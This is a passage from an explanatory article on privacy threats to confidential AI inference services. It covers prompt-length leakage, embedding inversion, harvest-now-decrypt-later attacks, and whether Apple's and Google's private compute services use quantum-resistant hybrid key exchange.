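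The length of the prompt still leaks. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real prompts and calculated how well an observer could narrow down which one a user had sent. Length alone left about 46 candidates on average. Adding the exact number of lookups left only three, so OTRO hides that number with dummy lookups, which brings the candidates back to about 46. A state that already has a copy of a document could get good evidence that the law firm had submitted it, though an observer can't reconstruct an unknown contract from its length.

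OTRO protects only the tokenizer and the step that turns the answer back into text. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered text from the step after tokenization, in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each token. They studied models running on a local computer. In a confidential GPU service, that lookup would normally happen on the GPU, where the host can't observe it, but a service that runs models on CPUs would have to hide the lookup too.

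### Recording prompts now to decrypt later

A state can record the law firm's traffic and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to break the key exchange. TLS has long used Diffie–Hellman for this exchange, and such a computer could calculate the secret *x* from the *g*^*x* that the customer sends, then derive the session's keys. It could also break RSA, but not the ciphers that encrypt the data itself, provided their keys are long enough.

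*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza et al., 2026) concludes that storing the recordings would cost a state very little. A million 50-page contracts, at 150 KB each, would fit on one 150 GB drive. The paper leaves out the cost of getting access to the traffic. The Salt Typhoon intruders already had such access at several telephone companies.

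They also cite expert surveys that put the arrival of such a computer between 2030 and 2040, and give a rule for deciding whether to worry. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is now the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years until the service changes its encryption, and *z* the years until the computer exists. If a negotiating position is sensitive for 15 years, the provider needs 2 years to switch and the computer arrives in 10, the sum is 17 and the ministry is already exposed. A press release that is secret for a week is not.

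Decryption would take substantial resources at first, so the number of keys an attacker must break matters. Modern TLS uses a new key exchange for each full connection, so the attacker must break each one separately. TLS 1.3 can refresh its keys during a long session, but it derives each new key from the last, so breaking the first exchange lets the attacker decrypt the whole session. Customers are more exposed if they encrypt their prompts directly to a public key in the server's quote, as the law firm did in the first example. If that is a Diffie–Hellman key, breaking it lets the attacker decrypt every recorded prompt encrypted to it.

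Because of this cost, a state would keep everything but decrypt only the sessions it cared about, choosing them by the customer's address or by the topic that traffic analysis suggested. Apple requires its servers to delete prompts after use, but that doesn't affect a copy someone made on the network.

### Which services use quantum-resistant encryption

ML-KEM, a key exchange that NIST approved in August 2024, is designed to resist quantum computers. Companies usually combine it with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. Apple's *Enhancing your app's privacy and security with quantum-secure workflows* includes one such hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and X25519, a common form of Diffie–Hellman. By late 2025, more than half of the traffic from human users on Cloudflare's network used quantum-resistant key exchange, according to Blanco-Romero and colleagues.

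It is harder to confirm that private inference services do the same. Apple treats recording for later decryption as a real threat from "extremely well-resourced attackers", and turned on quantum-secure TLS by default for system services in iOS 26. A connection gets this protection only if the server also supports it, and Apple's list of protected protocols doesn't name Private Cloud Compute. Neither does WWDC Notes' *Get ahead with quantum-secure cryptography*, which lists iCloud Private Relay and several other built-in services.

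Google's brief on Private AI Compute doesn't mention quantum computers. The customer's device encrypts its request with Noise, a framework that Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* describes as based on Diffie–Hellman, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In the design that paper describes, the Noise channel runs inside an ordinary TLS connection. If the TLS connection uses a hybrid key exchange, which adds a post-quantum algorithm, someone recording internet traffic would have to break that first. An intruder on the load balancer, where the TLS connection ends, could record the Noise traffic directly and would need to break only Noise.

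The same is true of any service with two layers of encryption, including PCC. A provider that upgrades only its web connections to hybrid key exchange protects customers from Salt Typhoon on the routers but not from an intruder on its own gateway. The law firm can check which key exchange its software uses for each layer and can withhold sensitive data unless both are hybrid.
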